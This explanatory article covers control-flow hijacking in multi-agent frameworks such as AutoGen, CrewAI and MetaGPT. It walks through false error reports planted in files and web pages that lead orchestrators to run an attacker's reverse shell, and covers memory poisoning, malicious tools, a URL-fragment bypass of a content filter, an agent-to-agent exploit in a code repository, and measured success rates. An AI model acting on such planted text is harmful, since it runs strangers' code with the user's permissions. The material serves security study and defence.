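# Code passed between agents in multi-agent frameworks: how untrusted content reaches the agent that runs it

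## What happens when one agent writes code and another runs it?

A language model produces text, but many of the things people want from one, such as a chart, a converted file or a working program, also require something to run code. Since 2023, developers have published software libraries that do this without a person in the middle. One component, built on a language model, writes a program. Another runs it and sends back the output, which the first component uses in the next step. Prominent open-source examples include AutoGen (from Microsoft Research and several universities), CrewAI and MetaGPT. These libraries save users a lot of copying and pasting, but they also mean that a program no human has read may run on a user's machine, and that the text used to produce it may include web pages and files written by strangers.

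An agent here is a language model with a role, instructions and tools, which software runs in a loop until it finishes its task. A multi-agent framework is a library that lets several agents exchange messages and share a task. The orchestrator decides which agent acts next, and may itself be an agent or a few lines of ordinary code. The executor runs the code it receives, and may be plain software or an agent with a code-running tool. The hand-off is the moment when code, a command or a file path passes from an agent to the executor.

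Frameworks differ in how they choose which agent acts next. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes a round robin, in which agents act in a fixed order, from a central orchestrator, which picks the next agent at each step based on what the others have just reported. Some central orchestrators also keep a ledger, a written record of the task's progress. In a round robin, the executor gets its turn whether or not anything has judged that code should run, while under a central orchestrator, another agent's report can bring the executor's turn forward.

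This section uses a few terms from computer security. A trust boundary is a point where data moves from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one, so the system should check the data there. Web browsers enforce one through the same-origin policy, which keeps a page from one site away from another site's data; Triedman and colleagues find the equivalent boundary in multi-agent systems blurry. Remote code execution means that an outsider can run a program of their choice on someone else's machine. A container, such as one created with Docker, is an isolated environment for running programs that still shares the kernel, or core, of the host's operating system. Indirect prompt injection, which Greshake and colleagues introduced in 2023, means planting instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the agent follows them. It is possible because a model receives its instructions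 and the content it reads as one stream of text.

The term "confused deputy" predates language models. It refers to a component with legitimate powers that is tricked into using them by someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy described an example in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. A user without that permission told the compiler to put its debugging output in a file in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records because it had no way to determine whose authority it was acting on.

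### AutoGen's writer and runner

*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a simple split in which one agent writes code and another runs it. It provides two ready-made agents. The assistant uses a language model to write code. The user proxy stands in for the human user and can ask a person for input or run code. When the assistant sends a message, the user proxy typically replies with whatever the person has typed or, if there is no input, runs any code in the message. Each incoming message triggers an automatic reply until a stopping condition is met, so the exchange continues without further prompting from outside.

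The software tells code from prose by its format. In the sample set-up in *Command Line Code Executor*, a page of Microsoft's AutoGen documentation, the writing agent is instructed to put Python or shell code in a fenced block (text between two rows of backticks), to label the block with its language, and not to use a block for anything that should not be run. The executor saves each block to a file and runs that file as a new process. The executing agent in this sample has no language model, so it cannot interpret the code it runs, and its human input setting is "NEVER". The writing agent can interpret code but cannot run it.

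A developer can put a person back between the agent that writes code and the agent that runs it by changing one setting. AG2, which continues AutoGen's early versions, compares the two agents to a programmer and a code interpreter. Its sample executor has the human-input setting at "ALWAYS", with a comment that this is for safety.

### CrewAI's coworker with a code tool

CrewAI divides the work differently. Developers define agents and tasks, and a manager agent can delegate part of the work to a coworker. If that coworker has a code tool, it both writes the program and runs it. The manager then sends only a request in words, and the source code passes only from the coworker's model to its own tool. Triedman and colleagues observed this pattern in their CrewAI runs, where the orchestrator ordered the coding agent to execute code.

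The tool was CrewAI's Code Interpreter Tool. According to CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026), CrewAI intended it to run Python inside a Docker container, and developers could enable it by adding it to an agent or by turning on the allow_code_execution setting. In May 2026, CrewAI announced that it had removed the tool, deprecated the setting and now points users to external sandboxes (isolated environments run by other companies). The architecture described above is therefore from earlier releases, including those used in the published attack tests.

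### MetaGPT's engineer, tester and data analyst

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge et al., 2023) imitates a software company. Its roles are a Product Manager, an Architect, a Project Manager, an Engineer and a QA Engineer, who handles testing. They exchange structured documents through a shared message pool, and each subscribes to the messages that concern it. A role acts once the documents it depends on have arrived, without a central agent choosing the next speaker.

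The paper and the released software differ on which roles run code. In the paper, the Engineer writes unit tests, runs them and debugs its own code, with at most three retries, while the QA Engineer formulates test cases. In the released software, the QaEngineer role also runs code. GitLab's security advisory *CVE-2024-23750* (2024) describes a flaw, present through version 0.6.4, in the function that role uses to start scripts.

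*engineer.py* (alexanderwu, 2023) implements the other side of this hand-off. The Engineer saves its files to the project's repository, then sends a message with an empty body to "Edward", the QaEngineer. A November 2023 revision had replaced file contents in messages with file names, and this version omits the names too. The message only signals that the work is ready, so the tester has to find the code in the repository.

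Before that signal, the model can review the code, but this review is off in the Engineer class unless a developer turns it on. *MetaGPT*, a walkthrough on the Chinese programming site Jishuzhan, reproduces a start-up function that by default turns review on and the running of tests off. The Engineer also asks the model whether a summary of the code leaves anything to do. If the limit on these rounds is zero, as it is by default in the same start-up function, the message goes to Edward whatever the model answers. Both checks concern the quality of the software. The nearest thing to a check on origin is an error that the Engineer raises when it cannot link a source file to a design document and a task document. That would catch a stray file in the folder, but not a file that the Engineer wrote from a contaminated design.

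MetaGPT also includes Data Interpreter, a data analysis system, which is the part that Triedman and colleagues attacked. *Data Interpreter* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a single agent with internal modules, and on that description no code passes between agents. One module divides the request into a graph of tasks, another turns each task into code, and a third runs the code and returns the result. The model then rewrites any code that failed. A task counts as a success if its code runs successfully, so verification comes after execution.

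The program matches this description. MetaGPT's introduction to it, *Data Interpreter (DI)*, calls it "an agent". XiangJinYu, in *InfiAgent-DABench*, reproduces the class that runs notebook cells (short snippets in an interactive Python session). That class is an "action", MetaGPT's word for something a role does. A printout in *MetaGPT-DataInterpreter源码解读*, a blog's reading of the source code, shows a single role with both the action that writes analysis code and the action that runs it.

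Data Interpreter is therefore one agent, inside which a model passes code to an interpreter. It still fits the formal definition used by Triedman and colleagues, in which a multi-agent system is a directed graph (A, C), where A is a set of n agents and C is a set of connections c(i, j) between agents i and j. The definition doesn't require i and j to differ, or n to exceed one, so an agent with a connection to itself qualifies. But the results for Data Interpreter are evidence about a single agent that reads hostile content and has an interpreter, and only the results for AutoGen and CrewAI are evidence about messages between agents.

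### A request to plot two share prices

Microsoft illustrated AutoGen 0.2.8 with a harmless request to plot how the share prices of Nvidia and Tesla had changed since the start of the year. The developer creates an assistant and connects it to a model, creates a user proxy with a working folder, and has the user proxy send the request.

The assistant's model now has its standing instructions and one sentence about share prices. It cannot check which Python libraries are installed on the machine or whether there is a network connection. It replies with some explanation and a fenced block of Python that would download the prices, work out the percentage changes and draw the chart.

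The user proxy receives this reply as text. If the developer has kept the human prompt on, a person can read the message and type an objection or a correction. The person can also skip the prompt with an empty reply, which lets the code run. To run it, the software extracts the block, writes it to a file in the working folder and executes the file. By default, version 0.2.8 runs the file in a Docker container and stops with an error if Docker is not running.

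The program fetches the prices and draws the chart. AutoGen then sends the assistant anything the program printed, along with its exit code, a number that signals success or failure. Microsoft shows the whole exchange for a simpler task, computing the fourteenth Fibonacci number. The assistant receives exit code 0 and the output 377, then turns them into a sentence for the user.

Error messages take the same route. If a charting library is missing, the error text goes to the assistant, whose default instructions tell it to fix errors and write the code again. The assistant may well reply with a command that installs the library, and the user proxy will run that too.

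| Component | What it receives | What it checks before the code runs |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's model | Standing instructions, the request, later the exit code and output | Nothing by rule, though the model may decline to write the code |
| Person at the prompt, if there is one | The assistant's full message | Whatever the person happens to notice |
| User proxy's software | The text of the message | Whether it contains a code block, and in which language |
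| Container or operating system | A file to run | Whether the process has permission for each operation, regardless of its purpose |

No row of the table includes a check on where the idea for the code came from. This does no harm in the share-price example, because only the user's sentence and the developer's instructions influenced the assistant. If the script had printed the text of a web page, that text would have entered the conversation along with the exit code, and the assistant would have based its next block of code partly on it.

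### Source code, file paths and status reports

In the share-price example the thing that crosses the hand-off is source code written for the task. This is the easiest case to guard, because the text that arrives is the text that will run, and a person, a filter or another model can read all of it first. (A short script can still download and start a longer one.)

A command or path that names a file to run identifies a program without showing its code, so a reviewer who reads only the messages between agents will see a file name and nothing to object to. The reviewer has to open the file and make sure that nobody changes it between the inspection and the run. The file may not even come from an agent. It may be an email attachment that the user saved last week. MetaGPT's empty message to its tester has the same problem, since the code is in the repository.

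A status or error report can give the orchestrator a reason to call the executor, even though the report contains no program and no apparent order. Triedman and colleagues distinguish data, the content that agents produce, from metadata, the status reports, error messages and progress updates that guide the system's next step. The orchestrator depends on metadata for ordinary work: the missing charting library gets installed only because an error report came back. In the simplest attack they describe, a file-reading agent reports an error, stating that a certain file will open only if it is executed. The orchestrator then tells the executor to run the file. To the executor, this looks like any other instruction from the orchestrator, with no sign of the hostile file's part in prompting it.

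That makes the orchestrator's decision a trust boundary, although none of the frameworks marks it as one. A guard that inspects code blocks would help in the share-price case but could miss the false error report.

### Why designers divide the work

Wu and colleagues argue for using several agents mainly on grounds other than security: models can take feedback from one another in conversation, differently configured agents can contribute different abilities, and models do better on complex tasks when these are split into simpler ones. They add that a team can develop, test and maintain each agent separately.

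Developers are reluctant to block code execution as a safeguard, partly because running code helps agents catch errors. In the first versions of MetaGPT, the model reviewed code without executing it and overlooked errors. Hong and colleagues report that letting the Engineer agent run its own tests raised the score on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, by 5.4 percentage points.

Dividing the work between agents can improve security if one of them checks the code. Wu and colleagues built such a system for questions about supply chains. A Writer produces code and sends it to a Commander, which asks a Safeguard agent whether the code is safe. The Commander runs the code only if the Safeguard clears it. If the Safeguard flags the code, the problem goes back to the Writer. They compared this system with a single agent that both wrote the code and judged its safety, using 100 coding tasks,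 half of them safe and half unsafe. The separate Safeguard raised the F-1 score for identifying unsafe code, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with GPT-3.5-turbo.

This is evidence for a separate reviewer, though it comes from two models now several generations old, and the gain was much smaller with the better one. It does not show that separating writing from running makes a system safer. The Commander runs the code in this design, and detection improved because the Writer no longer judged its own code. The comparison also did not include an outsider who plants a false report for the Commander to act on. AutoGen's basic pair of assistant and user proxy has no Safeguard, and Wu and colleagues warn that letting agents change their environment through code, for instance by installing packages, could be risky.

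With the roles split, an assistant cannot affect a disk or a network without an executor, and a developer can confine the executor without changing the assistant. But the executor in AutoGen's sample runs any well-formed code block it receives, so the assistant, and anyone who can influence what it writes, can use the executor's permissions for as long as the conversation lasts. Like Hardy's compiler, the executor has real authority but no record of on whose behalf it is acting. In MetaGPT, outside content can reach the agent that runs code through only a few documents. The Product Manager can search the web, its requirements go to the Architect, the Architect's design goes to the Engineer, and the Engineer can execute code.

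## How does hostile content get from a web page to the executor?

The false error report described above is the simplest case of what Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov call control-flow hijacking. In ordinary software, control flow is the order in which the parts of a program run. In a multi-agent system, it is the choice of which agent acts next and what task that agent receives. An attacker hijacks it by planting content that changes this choice, so that an agent with dangerous powers gets a turn or a task it would not otherwise have had. Triedman and colleagues released their paper in March 2025 and presented it at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) that year. The attack is also called MAS hijacking, from the abbreviation for multi-agent system.

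Under the threat model, which defines who attacks and how, the user is the victim and makes an honest request, and every agent is benign. The attacker controls only some content that the system reads during the task, such as a web page, a file or an email attachment, and cannot edit the user's prompt, the agents' standing instructions or the software that connects them.

These assumptions leave out some attacks that look similar. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a user who installs a third-party search agent with hidden instructions to have a smart-lock agent open the front door before each search. The attacker wrote that search agent, and a careful user might have avoided it. In the setting that Triedman and colleagues study, vetting the agents doesn't help because none of them is malicious.

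### From a saved file to a running program

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the documents in a folder. The system has an orchestrator, an agent that can open files but cannot run them, and an executor. One of the files came from an attacker and contains a program, along with text that resembles an error message.

1. The orchestrator asks the file-reading agent to open the file.
2. The agent opens it and finds an apparent error, according to which the file will open only if it is executed.
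3. The agent reports the error to the orchestrator, just as it would report a missing file or a wrong password.
4. The orchestrator still has a summary to deliver. It decides that executing the file is the way past the obstacle and sends the path to the executor.
5. The executor runs the file with whatever permissions it has.

The file-reading agent does nothing here that its developer would object to. It can't run code, and it accurately reports what it found. But the orchestrator receives a stranger's text as a report from another agent. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in July 2025, describes the agents in such a system as "confused deputies laundering malicious data from other agents".

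The laundering works because it turns data into metadata. The planted text starts out as data, because it is part of a file's contents. Once the file-reading agent repeats it as the reason the task has stalled, the orchestrator uses it as metadata, to decide what should happen next. Conventional software usually keeps the two apart. A function that reads a file returns the contents and the error code separately, so the text in the file doesn't affect the error code. Agents often send both as sentences in a single message. The orchestrator then has to rely on the wording, which the attacker chose, to tell which sentences describe the document and which describe the state of the system.

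The executor is in no better position to object. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that models generally do not learn to question the authority behind a prompt, so if the executor is itself an agent, its model probably has little training in doubting whoever gives it work. It may also lack the information it needs to object. Drawing on the research literature, *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) points out that each agent in a multi-agent system works with a fragment of the overall context. That makes it harder to check, for example, whether a web address is the one the user asked for. An executor that receives only a file path and an order to run the file cannot know that the user wanted a summary, which didn't require running any code.

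The same work suggests that agents might trust a message more when it comes from a peer than from an outside source. If so, passing the content through the file-reading agent helps the attacker, since the orchestrator might have trusted the file itself less.

### The graph and the trace

Triedman and colleagues' formal model adds an action trace to the graph of agents and connections. The trace lists the steps that agents take during a run, in order. Hijacking replaces the end of that list. If the ordinary trace is

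(s₁, …, sₖ, sₖ₊₁, …, sₙ),

the attacker's content comes into play at step k, and the trace becomes

(s₁, …, sₖ, s′ₖ₊₁, …, s′ₘ).

The first k steps, the prefix, stay the same. The attacker replaces the remaining steps, the suffix, with a sequence that can be longer or shorter than the original.

In the file case, the nodes are the orchestrator, the file-reading agent and the executor. The orchestrator has two-way connections with the other two, and the trace splits after the second step.

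| Step | Ordinary run | Hijacked run |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | Orchestrator asks for the file | The same |
| s₂ | File-reading agent opens it and reports back | The same action, but the report contains the false error |
| s₃ | Orchestrator writes the summary | Orchestrator tells the executor to run the file |
| s₄ | The task ends | Executor runs the file |
| s₅ | | Orchestrator receives the output and carries on |

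All the connections in the right-hand column were part of the design, and the attacker only changes the route the system takes through them. The orchestrator is supposed to be able to call the executor, so a rule listing which agents may contact which others would not block any step of the attack.

If the graph has no path from any agent that reads outside content to any component that runs code, planted text cannot cause code execution, however persuasive it is. The system in the example could have summarised documents without an executor. But many systems need such a path because their users want programs based on what the agents have read. The path can be very short, as in MetaGPT's single-agent Data Interpreter.

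Using the definition to detect attacks would be harder than the table suggests. An operator watching the system doesn't have the table's left-hand column for comparison. A language model can also respond differently to the same request, and a benign run may call the executor for a good reason, such as converting a document into a readable format.

### How the choice of next agent changes the attack

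In a round robin, the executor gets its turn anyway, so the attacker doesn't have to change the order of the agents. To get code run, the planted content has to influence an agent that writes code or appear as a code block in a message that the executor will accept. There is no orchestrator for a false error report to mislead, but an agent that writes code might respond to the report with a command to run the file. In the formal model, the agents still act in their usual order, but the content changes what they do after reading it.

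In a system with a central orchestrator, the attacker has to get the orchestrator to call the executor, which might otherwise never happen on a summarising task. But the orchestrator writes the order to the executor in its own words, so the planted text doesn't have to pass unchanged through several messages. It only has to mislead the orchestrator about what the task requires.

A task ledger could help or hinder the attack. If the orchestrator records the false error as an established fact, the error can influence its decisions long after the original report. But if the ledger also restates the user's goal, the orchestrator can check a strange next step against that goal. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger. The ledger has not proved to be a reliable defence, since Triedman and colleagues' attacks succeeded against several arrangements of agents. The next section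 compares the success rates.

The file case assumes that the attacker's program is already on the user's machine. An attacker who controls only a web page must first get the program downloaded. The web-reading agent opens the page and finds text that looks like a loading error and refers to a file that supposedly holds the missing content. The agent reports the error, and the orchestrator arranges for the file to be downloaded. The attack then continues as in the file case, with an order to run the downloaded file.

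At each extra step, an agent may stop or the attempt may fail by accident. The steps also hide where the program came from. By the time the executor receives the path, it points to a local file that the system itself put in its working folder. *From Monoliths to Swarms* lists this as a general weakness of multi-agent systems, because an attacker can spread malicious behaviour over several agents or tool calls so that no single step looks abnormal.

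### What the pajaMAS demonstrations add

Trail of Bits used Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a library for building agents, to build pajaMAS, a set of small systems that anyone can practice attacking. The basic one has an orchestrator, a web-surfing agent and a code execution agent. When a user asks for a summary of a web page, the orchestrator passes the job to the web-surfing agent. The page's content makes that agent hand control to the code execution agent, which runs the attacker's code.

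The one difference from the file case is that the web-surfing agent itself hands control to the executor, whereas the file-reading agent only reported to the orchestrator and left the decision to it. ADK gives agents a tool for transferring control to one another, so the attacker doesn't need to deceive the orchestrator.

The other systems in the set change one element at a time. They show that a route exists but don't measure how often an attack along it succeeds. Some of the hostile pages are also deliberately obvious. These systems are useful because they cover parts of a system that a single action trace leaves out.

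**Poisoned memory.** The web-surfing agent in this demonstration can save user preferences. The user has it visit a page written to look like a statement of preferences, and the agent saves a rule to pass any code it finds on web pages to the code execution agent. No code runs at this point. When the user later asks for a different page that contains code, the agent follows the rule and passes the code on. The second page doesn't need to include an instruction to delegate, so a filter that looks for such instructions could miss it.

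*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes the same two-phase pattern across separate sessions, using a hypothetical help desk agent. A customer's receipt contains a hidden instruction about refunds, which the agent saves as background. Six weeks later, the agent retrieves the note and approves a fraudulent payment. The logs show only a routine ticket in the first session and a routine refund in the second. In the formal model, content read in one run has replaced the suffix of another, and an investigator who has only the later trace will not find the cause.

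**Malicious tools.** In another demonstration, the web-surfing agent is given a tool whose name describes it as a safe parser of search results. The name alone is enough for the agent to trust the tool and use it unprompted. When certain content comes up, the tool inserts hostile instructions into the agent's response, and the attack proceeds as before. This goes beyond Triedman and colleagues' threat model, because the attacker controls part of the system. The extension is realistic, though, since developers often connect agents to tools written by strangers, and Trail of Bits notes that a tool's supplier can change it after the developer has approved it.

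The web-surfing agent can call the code execution agent, which can create web pages and send the web-surfing agent to read them. The attack uses this loop. When a user asks for a summary of a page containing code, the web-surfing agent has the code run, and the program sets up a second page on a local server inside the system. A comment in the code leads the code execution agent to send the web-surfing agent to this second page, which plants the standing preference from the memory demonstration. After this single successful run, any later page containing code can trigger the executor.

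The last variation adds a defence, a tool that uses a model to inspect content from the web. The attacker gets round it by putting the planted text in the web address, after the "#" sign, where a browser normally looks for the section of the page to show. The user might paste such an address without reading to the end, or it might come from another agent's output. The tool doesn't inspect the text in either case, because its developer assumed that hostile content could come only from web pages.

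A further demonstration uses poisoned memory to steal data, which makes it relevant to how much a container protects.

### A connection that nobody drew

In all these examples, a developer connected the agents on purpose. Trail of Bits warns that a multi-agent system can also form by accident when several agents share an environment. A year later, *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) described such a case in ADK's own public code repository.

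The repository used an automated agent to sort proposed code changes, which anyone could submit. The agent read each change, labeled it and posted a comment. A second, more privileged agent responded to comments containing a certain trigger, but only when they came from trusted people such as project members and collaborators. The sorting agent commented from an account with collaborator status, so if an outsider could get that agent to post the trigger, the privileged agent would treat the outsider's request as a collaborator's.

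Lisichkin tested this in a replica of the set-up. The sorting agent ignored his first attempt but complied later, when he presented the hand-over as an ordinary step in the project's contribution guidelines. The privileged agent then started, and because its configuration did not restrict its tools, it could run commands on the machine hosting the automation. Soon afterwards the project added one agent to analyse reported problems and another to write fixes, and Lisichkin found that the analysing agent could start the fixing agent in the same way.

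Pillar Security, which published this work, describes it as the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production environment. The configuration was real, but Pillar ran the demonstration in its own test environment, and it has an interest in the claim because it sells AI security. Google fixed the underlying problems and credited the report, but declined to pay a reward for the first finding because a maintainer would still have had to accept the malicious change.

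The case fits the graph model if the graph includes the connection through the comment thread. The privileged agent was started by software that correctly applied a fixed rule about who had posted the comment, not by an orchestrator weighing a false report. But the account identified only the agent that posted the comment, not the outsider who had prompted it. Hardy's compiler had the same problem with the billing file.

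### Is it a kind of prompt injection?

Triedman and colleagues present control-flow hijacking as distinct from indirect prompt injection, but Trail of Bits writes that it "can be seen as a variant of prompt injection" that targets control flow. The two sources agree on what happens in the attack, and Trail of Bits repeats the paper's finding that the attack can succeed even when individual agents have strong defences against injection.

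That finding is the best argument for treating it as distinct. In the file case, the file-reading agent follows no planted instruction, so the system would still run the file even if that agent resisted every known injection. The orchestrator never opens the hostile file. It responds to a report from an agent that it has good reason to rely on.

The orchestrator is also a language model, and it does what the attacker wants because of text that the attacker wrote. The text arrives through another agent, but the underlying weakness is still that the model receives instructions and content as one stream. Whether this counts as prompt injection depends largely on how strictly one reads the usual definition, in which the attacker plants instructions and the agent follows them. Taken literally, a false error report contains no instruction, only a false statement about a file, from which the orchestrator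 draws its own conclusion. But a statement that a file will open only if executed is very close to a request to execute it.

The two groups also built different examples. In the basic pajaMAS system, the web-surfing agent follows the page's instructions and calls the code execution agent itself, which looks like ordinary indirect injection followed by a delegation. The file-reading agent in the other group's example never follows injected instructions. Each group's label fits its own example, which may explain some of the disagreement.

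Later work suggests separating how the attacker gets in from what goes wrong afterwards. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* found that the request to unlock the front door could come from a malicious search agent, or from a benign one that had retrieved planted text. The smart-lock agent makes the same mistake in both cases, but only the second involves injection from outside. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* classes the confused deputy as a failure of authorisation. On this view, prompt injection is one way to start the attack, and it succeeds because no component checks who authorised the request. This describes the file case better than either label does alone.

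How hijacking is classified matters most for testing and for where a developer puts the defences. If it is just prompt injection, it seems reasonable to test whether each agent resists planted instructions and to put a filter in front of the agents that read outside content. If it is a fault in how agents pass work to each other, every agent can pass those tests while the system remains open to attack.

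Chu makes a broader version of this argument. The survey sorts attacks by the part of the system they target. It places indirect injection at the layer where agents use tools and coordination failures at a separate layer. It treats coordination failures as properties of the graph, which cannot be fixed by hardening one agent at a time. Chu also observes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, groups three attacks under "prompt injection" even though they need fundamentally different defences. No second person checked how Chu sorted the papers, and the file case doesn't fit neatly into one layer because it begins with a tool result that carries no mark of its origin and ends with the orchestrator's choice of the next agent. A defence could reasonably start at either point.

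Trail of Bits prefers the word "variant" but reaches much the same practical conclusion as the other side. It recommends putting security mechanisms in the orchestration layer, where the system decides which agent acts, and making them independent of any agent's judgement. The risk is that readers will take "variant" to mean that an existing injection filter is enough. The developer of the pajaMAS system with the web-only check made that assumption, and the attack came in through the address.

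## How often did the attacks succeed in tests?

The main measurements of control-flow hijacking come from Triedman and colleagues, who ran the same kind of attack against five orchestrators. Three belong to AutoGen: Magentic-One, a central orchestrator that keeps a task ledger; Selector, in which a model picks the next agent; and Round Robin. The other two are CrewAI's default orchestrator and MetaGPT's Data Interpreter. They used four models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

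They wrote three templates for the false error message and two wordings for the user's request, then ran each of the six combinations ten times, for a total of 60 runs per pairing of an orchestrator with a model. A complete round of the experiment covers 18 pairings and 1,080 runs. They tested CrewAI only with the two OpenAI models, half as many models as the other frameworks, so differences between its average and AutoGen's or MetaGPT's may partly reflect differences between OpenAI's and Google's models.

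*Agent System Orchestration Hijack*, an entry in the testing company Promptfoo's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes an example of a false error message that imitates a Python crash trace. The message claims that a security rule prevents the file from being read normally, and asks the agent reading it to have the executor run the file. This instruction supports Trail of Bits' description of hijacking as a variant of prompt injection, whereas the earlier file case contained only a false statement.

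The example also mentions an executor, so the attacker has to guess that the system has one, which is easy with a public framework. Promptfoo classes the attack as "black-box", meaning that the attacker needs no access to the model's inner workings.

### What counted as a success

The attacker's program was a reverse shell, which connects the victim's machine to the attacker's and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. Triedman and colleagues altered the executor to log any attempt to run this program instead of running it. They counted a trial as a success if the executor logged an attempt.

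This made the experiment safe to repeat hundreds of times, and nobody had to judge whether an agent's reply sounded compromised. But it measures whether the system ran the code, not the damage that would have followed. A run would have counted as a successful attack even if a firewall had blocked the outgoing connection or a container had limited what the attacker could reach. If the system had acted on the false error and called the executor but got the file path wrong, the run would have counted as a failed attack, although the attacker had already changed the system's control flow.

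### Results from web pages

In the web-redirect test, the planted page leads the system to a second file that contains the program. Triedman and colleagues report average success rates of 45% to 64% for the orchestrators. Rates for individual orchestrator-model pairs range from 2% to 100%. With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 58% to 90% of runs, depending on the orchestrator.

The average success rates are a poor guide to any one system. A developer runs one orchestrator with one model, and that pairing may be almost immune to these templates or may fail every time. Knowing the model isn't enough to predict the result, since changing the orchestrator while keeping GPT-4o moved the success rate by more than 30 percentage points.

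Two of the printed averages also don't match the figures beside them. The March 2025 version of the paper lists an average of 58% for both Magentic-One and Round Robin, but the mean of the four models' rates is 66.75% for Magentic-One and 76.5% for Round Robin. Unequal numbers of runs cannot explain the gap, since every pairing had 60 runs.

A copying error would explain why two rows have the same wrong average, but that is a guess. If the individual rates are right, both orchestrators did worse than the highest printed average of 64%. Round Robin's higher figure would make sense, because the executor gets its turn anyway. The individual rates are safer to use.

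Even the lowest rate, one success in 60 runs (about 2%), would matter to an attacker with a popular page. If 1,000 similar systems read the page and the rate held, about 17 would run the program.

### Local files, images and the MetaGPT exception

Triedman and colleagues also planted the text in local files, in images and on a single web page without a redirect. They gave the systems harmless tasks as a baseline. An attack can fail because the model distrusts the content or because the system is bad at opening files, and the attack rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

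The attack on MetaGPT succeeded 45% of the time through the web but only 3% of the time through local files. Data Interpreter often ran the attacker's program in the web test, so the lower figure does not show that it recognises hostile content.

The most likely explanation is how Data Interpreter reads files. It writes a few lines of Python that open the file and print its contents, whereas AutoGen's orchestrator may have only a file-reading agent's report to rely on. If the file is plain text, this code runs without an error, even if the printed text claims that the file cannot be opened. Data Interpreter counts a task as done when its code runs successfully, so it has no failure to repair and little reason to run anything else.

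On the web, the same code can fetch the first page without getting what the user asked for. The missing content appears to be in another file, so Data Interpreter has a reason to write more code, and a false error has more chances to influence what that code does. This explanation fits the two numbers and the program's design, but confirming it would require comparing the individual runs.

Data Interpreter is a single agent, so the 45% success rate against it also shows that the attack can work without any messages between agents. The local-file result suggests that splitting the work among agents may still affect how often the attack succeeds.

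### Older injections and direct requests

Triedman and colleagues compared their templates with two other approaches to find out whether the systems would run anything they came across. Injection templates that they planted from earlier research led to execution in 0% to 1% of runs. Direct requests to run the harmful code led to 67 executions, 61 of them with Gemini models.

As a control, the older templates show that the frameworks did not pass every piece of planted text to the executor, so the wording of the false error made a large difference. The results for direct requests differed between models, which a single figure for all four would conceal. With OpenAI's models, only six runs of the direct requests ended in execution, so the success of the false errors with those models is evidence that an attacker can get a result that a plain request would rarely get. With the Gemini models,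 some systems ran harmful code when asked outright, so the contrast between false errors and direct requests is weaker.

Comparing three new templates with a fixed set of old ones may be unfair. Triedman and colleagues wrote the new templates, which are false errors, for systems that have an executor and an orchestrator that looks for ways past an obstacle. The older templates came from research with other targets, and developers may also have trained models to resist well-known injections by the time of the test. An injection written for the same frameworks with the same care might have succeeded more often than the 0% to 1% measured for the older templates.

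CAISI, the AI centre at the US standards agency NIST, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found it much more robust than its predecessor against hijacking attacks from earlier evaluations. When the testers developed new attacks for that model, the success rate rose from 11% for the strongest old attack to 81% for the strongest new one. NIST concludes that evaluations need to adapt to the system under test.

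The same reasoning applies to the three false errors. Triedman and colleagues kept them fixed across all the orchestrators and models, which makes the results comparable, but a real attacker could adapt them to the target. For the pairing with a 2% success rate, they could install the same open-source framework, try dozens of variants and publish the one that worked best. The low rates are therefore poor evidence of safety. The high rates are still informative, because a fixed text that works in most runs is already a serious attack.

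The comparison is evidence that these frameworks were open to an attack that earlier templates missed. It is much weaker evidence that hijacking is inherently more effective than indirect prompt injection. To test that, people would have to optimise both kinds of text against the same system, with the same number of attempts.

### How precise is a rate based on 60 runs?

Suppose the attack succeeded in 35 of 60 runs, or 58%. If every run were an independent trial with the same chance of success, the Wilson formula would give a 95% confidence interval. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of runs and z = 1.96, the interval is

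[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For p = 35/60 and n = 60, this comes to about 46% to 70%.

The 60 runs, however, are ten repetitions of each of six prompts, so they are not independent samples of what an attacker might write. If one template suits GPT-4o, all ten of its repetitions are likely to do well, and the last nine add little information about how a different template would do. Statisticians account for this with a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. Dividing 60 by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent runs.

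The table uses ρ = 0.2 as an illustration, not as an estimate from the data. The design effect is then 2.8, so 60 runs give about as much information as 21 independent runs.

| Successes in 60 runs | Observed rate | Interval if all runs are independent | Interval if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.3% to 9% | 0.1% to 18% |
| 35 | 58% | 46% to 70% | 38% to 76% |
| 54 | 90% | 80% to 95% | 71% to 97% |
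| 60 | 100% | 94% to 100% | 85% to 100% |

In the extreme case where repeating a prompt adds no information, the sample size would be six, and the interval around 58% would run from about 24% to 86%.

The simple interval of 46% to 70% is wide enough, and possibly a little too wide, for estimating how often these six prompts work on average. It is too narrow for estimating how often false errors of this kind work in general, because three templates are a small sample of what people could write. Even the wider intervals assume that the templates are a random sample, and researchers who design an attack don't choose their texts at random.

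The large differences remain despite this uncertainty. The lowest and highest GPT-4o rates, 58% and 90%, differ by 32 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 17 to 46 points if the runs are treated as independent and about 7 to 56 points if ρ = 0.2. A gap of five or ten points between two orchestrators could easily disappear with a different set of templates, which is another reason not to rank the frameworks by their averages.

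### Tests of later systems

All four models in the experiment are now several generations old. Newer ones might be less likely to follow instructions in an error message to run an unknown file. But they might also be better at finding the second file, downloading it and working out how to run it, which would help the attacker. The 2025 results don't show which effect is larger.

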